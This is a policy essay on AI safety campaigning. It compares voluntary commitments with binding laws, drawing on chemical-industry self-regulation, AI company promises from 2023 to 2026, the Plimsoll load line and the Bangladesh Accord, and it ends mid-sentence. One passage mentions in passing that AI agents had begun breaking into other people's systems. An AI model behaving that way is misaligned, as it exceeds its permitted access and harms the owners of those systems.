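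Companies should therefore offer more when a law is more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with American data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of legislation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The measure is indirect, because people who join such groups may also sue polluters or boycott them. But the finding suggests that campaigners can get results without getting a law passed, as long as companies think one might pass.

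*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes self-regulation as a potentially powerful way to forestall government rules, because an industry can show legislators that it polices itself. A factory's neighbours can measure whether the air is cleaner, but few legislators can tell whether an AI company has run a proper safety test, so the company might forestall rules with a promise it doesn't keep.

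Governments sometimes sponsor voluntary agreements too. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that these may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition rules out anything stronger. In that case the agreement doesn't deprive campaigners of a law, because the opposition would have blocked one anyway.

### A worked sum

Suppose a campaign thinks a testing law would be worth 100. The companies offer a voluntary promise that would be worth 50 if kept, and the campaign expects them to keep it half the time. The campaign estimates a 60% chance of a law if it refuses the offer and a 20% chance if it accepts, because many legislators would then think the problem was solved.

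| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the law | 60% of 100 = 60 | 20% of 100 = 20 |
| Expected value of the promise | 0 | 50% of 50 = 25 |
| Total | 60 | 45 |

The campaign should refuse the voluntary offer, provided the chance of a law after a refusal is above 45%. If a law is worth 100 and accepting the offer is worth 45, a 30% chance of a law makes refusing worth only 30. Nobody can estimate the chance of a law precisely enough to be sure which side of 45% it falls on, and people who have spent years on a bill are likely to overestimate it.

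The calculation assumes that the companies would drop their promise if the campaign rejected it, but they can go ahead without anyone's permission. If they did, and legislators still took the campaign's refusal seriously, refusing would be worth 85. But legislators might relax as soon as they read about the promise. The chance of a law would then be 20% whether the campaign accepted or refused, so its answer would hardly matter.

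The sum also leaves out timing. A promise can take effect within weeks, while the first audits under the Illinois law start in 2028. Two years of imperfect testing may be worth a lot if the most dangerous models arrive in that time. The sum counts the promise at full value even when a law passes. If the law replaced the promise, accepting would be worth 40.

The 50% chance that companies keep their word can probably change too. Companies make promises partly because they fear a law, so they may become less careful about keeping them once that fear has gone. If a campaign accepts an offer and then disbands, a promise worth 25 could become worth much less.

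### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careless firms hurt the reputations of careful ones.

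Canadian chemical companies introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created its version in October 1989 and required every member to join. The trade magazine Chemical Processing acknowledges the argument that the programme began as a defence, because the industry had to act quickly "to head off an avalanche of regulation".

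American members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for the results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

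To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories have had to file since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Without this comparison, members would have looked worse simply because they were larger.

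Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong to the programme. King and Lenox found no sign that membership made companies improve faster, and in some of their tests members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when the study controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

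Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since the programme began, even though non-members were improving at least as fast. Anyone judging a voluntary promise on AI needs a similar comparison. If companies that signed run more safety tests than they did two years ago, it matters whether companies that didn't sign do too.

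King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can see what companies actually do. Their example of success was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. It twice passed its own findings on a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

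The chemical industry did add outside checks to Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme. In 2002 its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, American members had to get outside certification for their wider Responsible Care work. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later pointed to a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

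Outside certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that the certifiers checked a company's management system rather than its emissions. The Illinois audit could have the same weakness, since it checks procedures rather than models.

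*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, offers the most favourable evidence for the programme. It covers 1988 to 2001, before outside certification. Members' plants had serious accidents more often than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, but companies with hazardous plants may have had more reason to join. After adjusting for this, the study estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. The finding depends heavily on the adjustment and is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use.

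Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also accept that the programme did not reduce pollution. They attribute the contrast to what companies stood to gain. Accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many of them by being careful. Cutting pollution requires expensive equipment and often earns the company nothing. By the same logic, an AI company will probably keep a promise to test for faults that drive customers away, but it has less to gain from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

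In 1990, the year after Responsible Care began in the United States, Congress still ordered new rules to prevent chemical accidents. But Responsible Care may have helped to delay a later law. In 2002 a Senate committee voted 19 to 0 for a bill to protect chemical plants from terrorists. The industry opposed the bill and pointed to its own security programme, and the bill died. Federal security rules for chemical plants did not arrive until 2007.

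### The 2023 and 2024 AI promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The promises included having internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

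Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

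The scores measure what companies published, which may be less than what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about how it did so would score zero, even though most of the promises did not require publication. Other scores are too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Every company met the criterion for reporting its models' capabilities, but such reports also help to advertise the models.

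Wang and colleagues give only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The paper also criticises the White House for creating no way to monitor the promises. Nobody had to report whether a company had changed anything after signing.

Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

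The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more detailed. Companies signed it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and others joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company could keep both promises without using outside testers.

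*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall, although Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standards are demanding for a young industry.

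Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could object or demand a justification. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For example, OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention the difference.

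The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments that companies added. With those included, just under half of all material changes were for the worse. Zhu also used AI models from Anthropic, one of the seven companies, for much of the classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. The evidence is stronger that readers had trouble following the changes. In 64% of cases, the company did not explain what had changed and in which direction in its own account of the revision. That figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as an explanation.

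### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published one because the release was "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google did not answer when reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

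Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later the company added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

PauseAI thought this broke the Seoul promises and called a protest for 30 June, expecting more than 100 people. Its volunteers also wrote to their representatives. On 29 August the group released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, which accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asked Google DeepMind's chief executive to treat any publicly available model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers for every model.

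In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reports that a spokesperson said the company was keeping its public commitments. The spokesperson also said that those checking its models included Britain's AI Security Institute, the new name for the government's testing body. Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release. The institute's work therefore could not have affected the decision to release the model.

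PauseAI had a good case that Google failed to explain how governments were involved, since reporters asked and got no answer. Its complaint about the late report was harder to prove because the Seoul text set no deadline for publication and did not settle whether an "experimental" release counted as deployment. Google could insist it had kept its commitment, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

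Still, the Seoul text was more useful to the campaign than a vaguer promise would have been. The campaign could quote a numbered commitment, ask Google a factual question and show parliamentarians that Google had not answered it. The letter's three requests, about a definition, a timetable and the testers' names, also showed what the next agreement needed to include. The companies could have settled all three in Seoul.

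### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The two-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 was more specific about who should check whom. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, looking for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
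3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord uses the word "should" and sets no penalty for non-compliance. None of its four layers requires the company to publish what the auditor finds, so a company could keep a damning report private. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Competitors have some reason to expose one another's failures, but a company that accuses a rival invites scrutiny of its own record.

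The timing fits the idea that companies offer promises to avoid laws. Public alarm had peaked that month, and on the day of the signing a senator failed to pass a bill on access to models before release. Eastland reports that the accord was an attempt to avoid new government rules. But Trump had also said that day that he would not support guardrails, so a federal law was unlikely with or without an accord. Lyon's explanation, that a government uses a weak agreement when a stronger measure is politically infeasible, fits at least as well.

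The accord changed the administration's position. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". After the president endorsed outside auditors in writing, it became harder for Republicans to reject a testing bill by arguing that nobody should do such audits.

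France led a further agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. That wording is hardly stronger than what companies accepted in Seoul two and a half years earlier, before their AI agents had begun breaking into other people's systems.

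### Whether promises replace laws or lead to them

Critics of voluntary promises think such promises replace laws. The defeat of the 2002 chemical security bill fits this view fairly well, and the White House accord does too, for now. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who already favoured self-regulation, welcomed the accord as a source of "oversight and transparency". Legislators who oppose a testing law can now point to the accord as the alternative.

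Other people think promises create a practice that legislators later make compulsory. The Seoul commitments are the best example. When California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of rules and real cases, includes this finding. New York's disclosure rule on outside evaluators closely resembles the Seoul promise.

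Audits also began as voluntary commitments. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). A year later, the Illinois legislature voted to require such reviews from every large developer. The earlier promises made it harder to argue that audits were impossible, and a company that already pays for an audit has a reason to want its rivals to pay for one too.

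However, a law based on a voluntary commitment may keep that commitment's weaknesses. Companies wrote their own frameworks when these were voluntary, and they still write them under the state laws. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Zhu found no fall in the share of undisclosed changes after California's law took effect in January 2026, though the comparison covers only eight revisions.

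Companies' voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 don't fit either account neatly. Within months, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. The promises outlasted the order, but by then nobody in government was checking whether companies kept them.

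These cases suggest that a promise is more likely to lead to a law when it produces something legislators can copy. Once frameworks had been published, state legislators could require them and define the term in law. An unpublished audit, which the White House accord permits, would give legislators much less to copy. It also helps if another legislature can act when the first does not. The Seoul promises came before state laws in California, New York and Illinois, while Congress did not act on them.

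### Terms that make an offer worth taking

Besides accepting or rejecting an offer as it stands, a campaign can ask for terms that make companies more likely to keep their promise or a law more likely to pass. In the worked example, suppose better terms raised the chance that companies keep the promise from 50% to 80%, and the chance that a law passes after acceptance from 20% to 40%. Accepting would then be worth 80, compared with 60 for refusing.

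A deadline is the easiest term to get, as the White House accord's end-of-December date for hiring auditors shows. The deadline should cover the first report as well as the hiring, because a company can sign a contract quickly and then delay the work for a year.

The offer should also name the tester and specify what it may see. "Independent external auditor" could mean an accounting firm that reads documents for a week or a specialist body with months of access to unreleased models. In the Gemini dispute, Google said that outsiders had tested the model, but nobody could judge the claim without knowing who they were, what they had tested and when. Testing that is meant to affect a release has to happen before the release.

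Companies should agree to publish the tester's conclusions, with secrets removed under a rule set in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a public report on what each company has done should follow six months after the signing. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their commitments and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. That would stop a company from promising an outside test in a speech and quietly dropping it from the next version of its framework.

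Agreement to legislation is the term companies are most likely to resist, and it does the most to protect a future law. General support for "sensible regulation" is worth little, so a company should name the bill or clause it supports and promise not to pay a trade association to fight it. OpenAI came close to naming a clause when it backed the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments, but its president's donations to Leading the Future show why the promise about funding also matters.

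For example, campaigners could have answered the White House accord with this counter-offer:

- Each company names its auditor by 31 December 2026 and gives it access to models in internal use.
- The auditor publishes its main conclusions by 30 June 2027, including any access the company refused.
- The company announces any change to these terms 30 days in advance.
- The company supports a federal bill that would make the same audit compulsory, and says so in writing to the relevant committees.

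A company could still break all four terms, but campaigners could then point to a missed date or a withdrawn letter, which is much easier to explain to a legislator than a disagreement over what "appropriate" means. They could also ask for a contract that a court or arbitrator can enforce, as unions did with clothing brands in Bangladesh.

If the companies refuse every term, campaigners lose little by withholding their endorsement, because the companies remain free to do what they promised. The campaign should keep its bill moving and watch how legislators talk about the offer. If legislators who once supported the bill start saying they want to give the promise time to work, the promise has begun to replace the law. Campaigners can then ask those legislators to name a date when they would stop waiting.

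## Writing a duty that can be enforced

A concession binds a company only if someone else can enforce it and a breach has consequences for the company. A statute does not guarantee this. In 1876 the British Parliament passed a law against overloading ships that let each shipowner decide what counted as overloading. A private contract can sometimes be enough. In 2013 unions and clothing brands signed a contract on factory safety in Bangladesh, and the unions later used it to take two brands to arbitration.

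### The ship's load line

A heavily loaded ship floats low, so it has less buoyancy to spare and waves wash over the deck more easily. In the 19th century a deeper load earned the owner more in freight charges, and insurance often paid out if the ship sank, so the crew took most of the risk.

Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Liberal MP, took up the subject in 1870. In January 1873 he published *Our Seamen*, which accused owners of sending men out in rotten, overloaded ships. He wanted the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, to mark a fixed loading limit on every hull, and his bill to require this failed by three votes in June 1874. When the government dropped its own shipping bill the next summer, Plimsoll shook his fist in the prime minister's face. The public took his side, and within weeks Parliament passed a temporary Act that let the Board detain ships it thought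 unseaworthy.

That Act also introduced a line that owners marked at the depth beyond which they did not intend to load. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, traces it to a proposal by Charles Norwood, a shipowner and MP who had unsuccessfully sued Plimsoll over the book. Plimsoll had asked for a different line, but he apparently supported Parliament's decision to make this one permanent in 1876, and two years later he told his constituents "my special work is done".

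Under the 1876 Act, the centre of a disc on the ship's side showed the depth "to which the owner intends to load the ship". An owner could be fined for submerging his mark, but one who planned to overload could avoid the fine by placing the disc higher. One captain in Cardiff reputedly painted his on the funnel. AI companies are in a similar position when a law penalises them only for breaking a safety framework they wrote themselves.

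Officials could still detain a ship they thought overloaded, even if its disc was well above the water. But they had no agreed measure of overloading to cite, and the Board had to compensate the owner if it detained a ship without reasonable cause.

Parliament had let shipowners choose where to put the load line, largely because nobody could agree where it should go. The royal commission that followed Plimsoll's book declined to recommend a fixed line. In the 1876 parliamentary debate, one speaker warned that government control of loading would "crush the very life out of the trade". Opponents of mandatory AI testing now make much the same two arguments, that there is no agreement on where to set the limit and that government control would stifle the industry.

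### Who drew up the tables

The missing standard came mostly from Benjamin Martell, chief surveyor of Lloyd's Register, a private society that inspects and classifies ships. In 1873 he had begun work on tables of freeboard, the height of the deck above the water. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line*, he had surveyors at various ports report how deep ships were sitting, then used the results to set freeboards for each type of vessel. He submitted the tables in 1882, and the society changed them after talks with shipowners and shipbuilders.

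In late 1883 Joseph Chamberlain, President of the Board of Trade, appointed an expert committee under Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy. It included shipowners and insurers. In August 1885 the committee unanimously recommended tables that drew heavily on Martell's.

The Board started using the tables without waiting for a law. Its *Instructions to Surveyors* told officials not to detain a ship for overloading if its line and load both followed the tables, and to accept a certificate from Lloyd's Register as proof. Ships without an assigned freeboard would get "particular notice". Owners could still choose their own line, but doing so increased the risk of delay in port.

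This suited careful owners too, because they no longer had to guess what an inspector would think. According to a summary in Papers Past, a later royal commission recommended making the tables compulsory. In return, the Board would lose its power to detain ships at its discretion, except those loaded below the statutory mark. Hansard's *Second Reading* records Lord Herschell telling the House of Lords in 1890 that most shipowners accepted the change.

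The 1890 Act changed only a few words of the old one, as the Hongkong Government Gazette's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1890* shows by printing the two versions together. The disc now showed the depth "to which it shall be lawful to load the ship", and the tables fixed its position. Owners could still have the line certified by Lloyd's Register, another society that the Board had approved or one of the Board's own officers, but they gained little from the choice because every certifier had to use the same tables. A further Act in 1894 treated any ship with its disc submerged in salt water as unsafe and made this sufficient cause to detain it, according to the Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894*. Officials could then justify detaining a ship by checking its waterline, where before they had needed to defend a judgement about its seaworthiness.

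Lord Ravensworth, who had argued in 1876 for leaving responsibility with shipowners, still disliked the idea. He told the Lords that freeboard did not make a ship seaworthy, because the strength of the hull and the placing of the cargo mattered far more. He also expected owners to build for the law instead of for safety, as they had when tax rules based on tonnage encouraged deep, narrow ships that sank in heavy seas. The government's spokesman admitted that the line guaranteed nothing, but replied that an obviously overloaded ship was dangerous even if nothing else was wrong with it. Both men had a point, because a clear test is easier to enforce but also easier to satisfy without improving safety.

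### Whether the load line saved lives

In February 1897 the president of the Board of Trade told MPs that wrecks and similar casualties had killed an average of 472 seamen a year in British steamers and 629 in sailing ships over the previous ten years, according to Hansard. These official figures don't fit what Plimsoll's biographer Nicolette Jones told the Camden New Journal, which was that Plimsoll cut drownings in shipwrecks "from hundreds a year, to maybe dozens".

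Hansard's *Loss of Life at Sea* records an earlier president's statement that the death rate from wrecks and casualties fell from 1 seaman in 79 in 1881 to 1 in 256. But 1881 was one of the three worst years on record at the time, so almost any later year would have looked better. Ships were also changing. Sailing ships lost 9.6 men per thousand a year to wrecks and steamers lost 3.2, so moving 1,000 men from sail to steam would have saved about six lives a year without any change in how ships were loaded.

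Herschell roughly estimated how many lives a better line could save. Investigators had blamed overloading for 30 of the 65 missing ships they examined. If the same share applied to all the ships that went missing in the previous eight years, overloading had killed 434 people, or about 54 a year. That is about 5% of the yearly wreck deaths the Board reported in 1897. The real number was probably higher, because overloading must also have sunk ships that didn't go missing, but the line could never have prevented most deaths at sea.

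Nobody checked systematically at the time whether the new rules made ships safer. *Loss of life at sea from shipping British coal since 1890*, a retrospective study of the largest British export trade by weight, found that deaths stayed high after the rules took effect and that exporting a ton of coal was more dangerous than mining it. The study links the later improvement to steam and diesel engines and to better communications. The load line is therefore a good example of how to make a duty enforceable, but a much weaker example of one that transformed safety.

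Glover credits Plimsoll with drawing attention to the problem but thinks others did the hard work of solving it. Glover is ungenerous, and he is related to a shipowner who attacked Plimsoll's book, but he is right about the tables. Plimsoll won a law in three years, but he declared victory when it still contained a clause that Parliament took another 14 years to repair.

### The Bangladesh Accord

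On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. The shops and a bank on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories for Western buyers, but they were there to check working conditions and did not assess whether the building was structurally sound.

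After a fire killed 29 garment workers in December 2010, Bangladeshi unions, the Clean Clothes Campaign and the Worker Rights Consortium drafted a contract under which brands would accept independent inspections and help to pay for repairs. Walmart and Gap turned it down. PVH, which owns Tommy Hilfiger, signed in March 2012 as ABC News was preparing a report on the deaths, and the German retailer Tchibo signed later that year. But the contract needed four companies to take effect, so it was not in force when a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 110 people in November 2012.

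After Rana Plaza, the global unions IndustriALL and UNI gave brands until 15 May to sign a revised agreement. More than a million people signed petitions. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed on 13 May, and other large European retailers quickly followed. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh ran for five years. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who was independent of the brands, the unions and the factories. Engineers working for the inspector checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The Accord had to publish their report on each factory within six weeks, along with any repair plan.

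The agreement's most powerful clause required every signatory to warn, and then stop buying from, any factory that refused an inspection or did not make repairs. Although a factory could survive losing one customer, few exporters could survive losing H&M, Zara's owner and Primark together. Brands also had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. A union that thought a brand was not doing its part could complain to the steering committee and then go to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

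The first round of inspections covered about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, over 70 per factory. The programme later grew to more than 1,600 factories. The factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the first inspections by the time the original agreement ended in 2018, and more than 90% by 2020. Many factories were years late, and a large number still had a few expensive repairs left.

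### The arbitration cases

The unions brought two cases in 2016, each against a global brand. They argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers fix hazards on time nor ensured that the suppliers could afford the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. One brand settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The other settled in January 2018, agreeing to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund to support workers, IndustriALL reported. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal closed both cases in July 2018.

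The published settlement works out at about $13,000 or less per factory, a small sum for a global brand but still one of the largest payments of its kind. Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* notes that the tribunal kept the brands' names confidential, so customers could not respond. A right to enforce is also much less useful to a group that can't pay for a lawyer, and the unions had free representation from Covington & Burling, a large American law firm.

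### The brands' own Alliance

Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 28 members and covered about 700 factories. The Alliance used much the same technical standard as the Accord and published repair plans, and its members stopped buying from factories that fell too far behind on repairs. But no union signed the Alliance agreement, so no union could take a member to arbitration.

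The results were similar. When it closed in December 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of repairs and that it had suspended 178 factories. This counts against the view that the unions' power to enforce explains the Accord's success. However, several hundred factories supplied members of both programmes, and journalists constantly compared the two, so the Alliance might have achieved less without the Accord beside it. The more cautious conclusion is that factories made repairs mainly because brands threatened to stop buying from them. Arbitration mattered when brands failed to make that threat.

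In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau tested part of the Alliance's work more directly by randomly choosing which of 84 factories would face enforcement of a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees. Enforcement improved compliance and did not make the factories less competitive. But poorly managed factories hardly improved, which suggests that pressure works best on companies that already know how to respond.

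Factory owners had good reasons to complain. They had not signed the Accord, but had to obey its inspectors and pay for most of the repairs. The labour relations scholar Mark Anner found in *Binding Power* (2018) that the prices brands paid had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza. Owners and ministers also objected that foreigners were running a parallel regulator. A factory took the Accord to court, and in 2020 its work in Bangladesh passed to a new body on which owners had seats.

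Other people credit the disaster itself. After Rana Plaza, the United States suspended trade preferences for Bangladesh, the government raised the minimum wage and changed its labour law, and brands feared being linked to another collapse. The economists Bossavie, Cho and Heath found that conditions for garment workers improved compared with those of other manufacturing workers, but their estimate combines the effects of all these changes. The best evidence that the disaster is not the full explanation comes from about 1,500 factories that neither group covered and the government inspected under its own programme. Years later, these factories had finished well under half of their repairs. They were also poorer and had fewer large foreign customers, so comparing them with the Accord's factories exaggerates what the Accord added.

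### Eight parts of an enforceable duty

A legislature could pass this sentence: "Every large frontier developer shall obtain an independent assessment of the safety of its models." A company could comply without learning anything, though the wording sounds strict. The two cases show what the sentence leaves out.

| | Load line, 1876 | Load line, 1890 | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The owner | Official tables | The Accord, building on the national code |
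| What triggers a test | An official's suspicion | Marking the ship, then each loading | A signatory buying from the factory |
| Who chooses the tester | Nobody certifies the line | The owner, from approved bodies | Brands and unions jointly |
| Access | Anyone can see the disc | Anyone can see the disc | Brands must make suppliers admit inspectors |
| Who sees the result | Anyone on the quay | Anyone on the quay | The public |
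| What follows a failure | A fine, or detention if officials can justify it | A fine, or detention for a submerged disc | Repairs, then loss of every signatory's orders |
| Who can enforce | The Board of Trade | The Board of Trade | Unions and brands, by arbitration |
| When it starts | Continues a temporary Act | After six months | On signing |

The sentence sets no standard for "safety", so the company would supply its own, which was the flaw of 1876. The law should name the body that writes the standard and say how it can change it, because whoever controls later revisions can loosen the duty without going back to the legislature. In 1906 the Board of Trade let some modern ships load six to twelve inches deeper after consulting the bodies that certified load lines but no representatives of the seamen (Hansard, *Freeboard on Cargo Ships*, 1906). A minister reported in 1911 that deaths had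 since fallen, so the decision may have been right, but the people on board had no say in it.

A testing duty needs a trigger that determines when a model must be tested. Without one, a developer could pay for an assessment in January and release five untested models by December. The trigger also has to be hard to avoid. If testing depends on "release", a company can call a launch experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or use the model only internally. A date, an amount of training computation or the first internal use is harder to dispute.

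The choice of tester matters most when the standard is vague. Shipowners could pick their certifier without much harm because the tables left certifiers little room to be lenient. If an AI assessor has to decide whether risk is "acceptable", a developer that can choose among ten assessors will probably find a lenient one. A legislature that can't yet write a precise standard therefore has more reason to take the choice away from the developer.

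Anyone on the quay could see a ship's disc, but assessors can't see a model's dangerous abilities without access to it. A company could give its assessor two days with the public chatbot, whose filters block discussion of weapons, while its own staff use a version without them. The duty should require companies to provide the unfiltered model, access to relevant records and staff, and enough time and computing power to test the model properly. It should also specify the consequences of refusing, or a company may be better off refusing the test than failing it.

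If only the company sees the report, it can hide a bad one. But publishing all of it would be reckless, because it might contain instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. It is sensible to send the full report to the regulator and publish the result, the tests and any limits on the tester's access. The Accord's published reports let a union see that a factory had missed a deadline and ask the factory's customers why.

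Failing a test must cost the developer more than fixing the problem. The owner of a detained ship lost money every day it stayed in port, and so had a reason to unload some cargo quickly. A fixed fine works less well on a company that expects to earn billions from a launch. The law could require the developer to fix the fault by a set date or stop using the model, with faster action for the most dangerous findings. It should not let the developer decide whether a finding counts as a failure.

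The duty also needs an enforcer who is willing and able to act. If only the Attorney General can enforce it, and has no staff who understand AI, a company that breaks it may never face a case. It helps if someone else, such as a whistleblower or an affected group, can also ask a court for an order. Companies would reasonably worry about frivolous claims. One answer was the old rule that the Board of Trade had to pay when it wrongly detained a ship, but that rule probably also made officials hesitate to stop ships they should have stopped.

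Finally, a duty needs a start date that nobody can postpone by doing nothing. The 2012 agreement in Bangladesh needed two more signatures to take effect, and it did not get them before the Tazreen factory burned. An AI law can fail in the same way if testing starts only after an agency publishes standards and the agency never does. Parliament handled this better in 1890. Ministers doubled the delay from three months to six, as Hansard records, but the law's start date was fixed and the tables it relied on already existed.

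A fuller version of the sentence might read:

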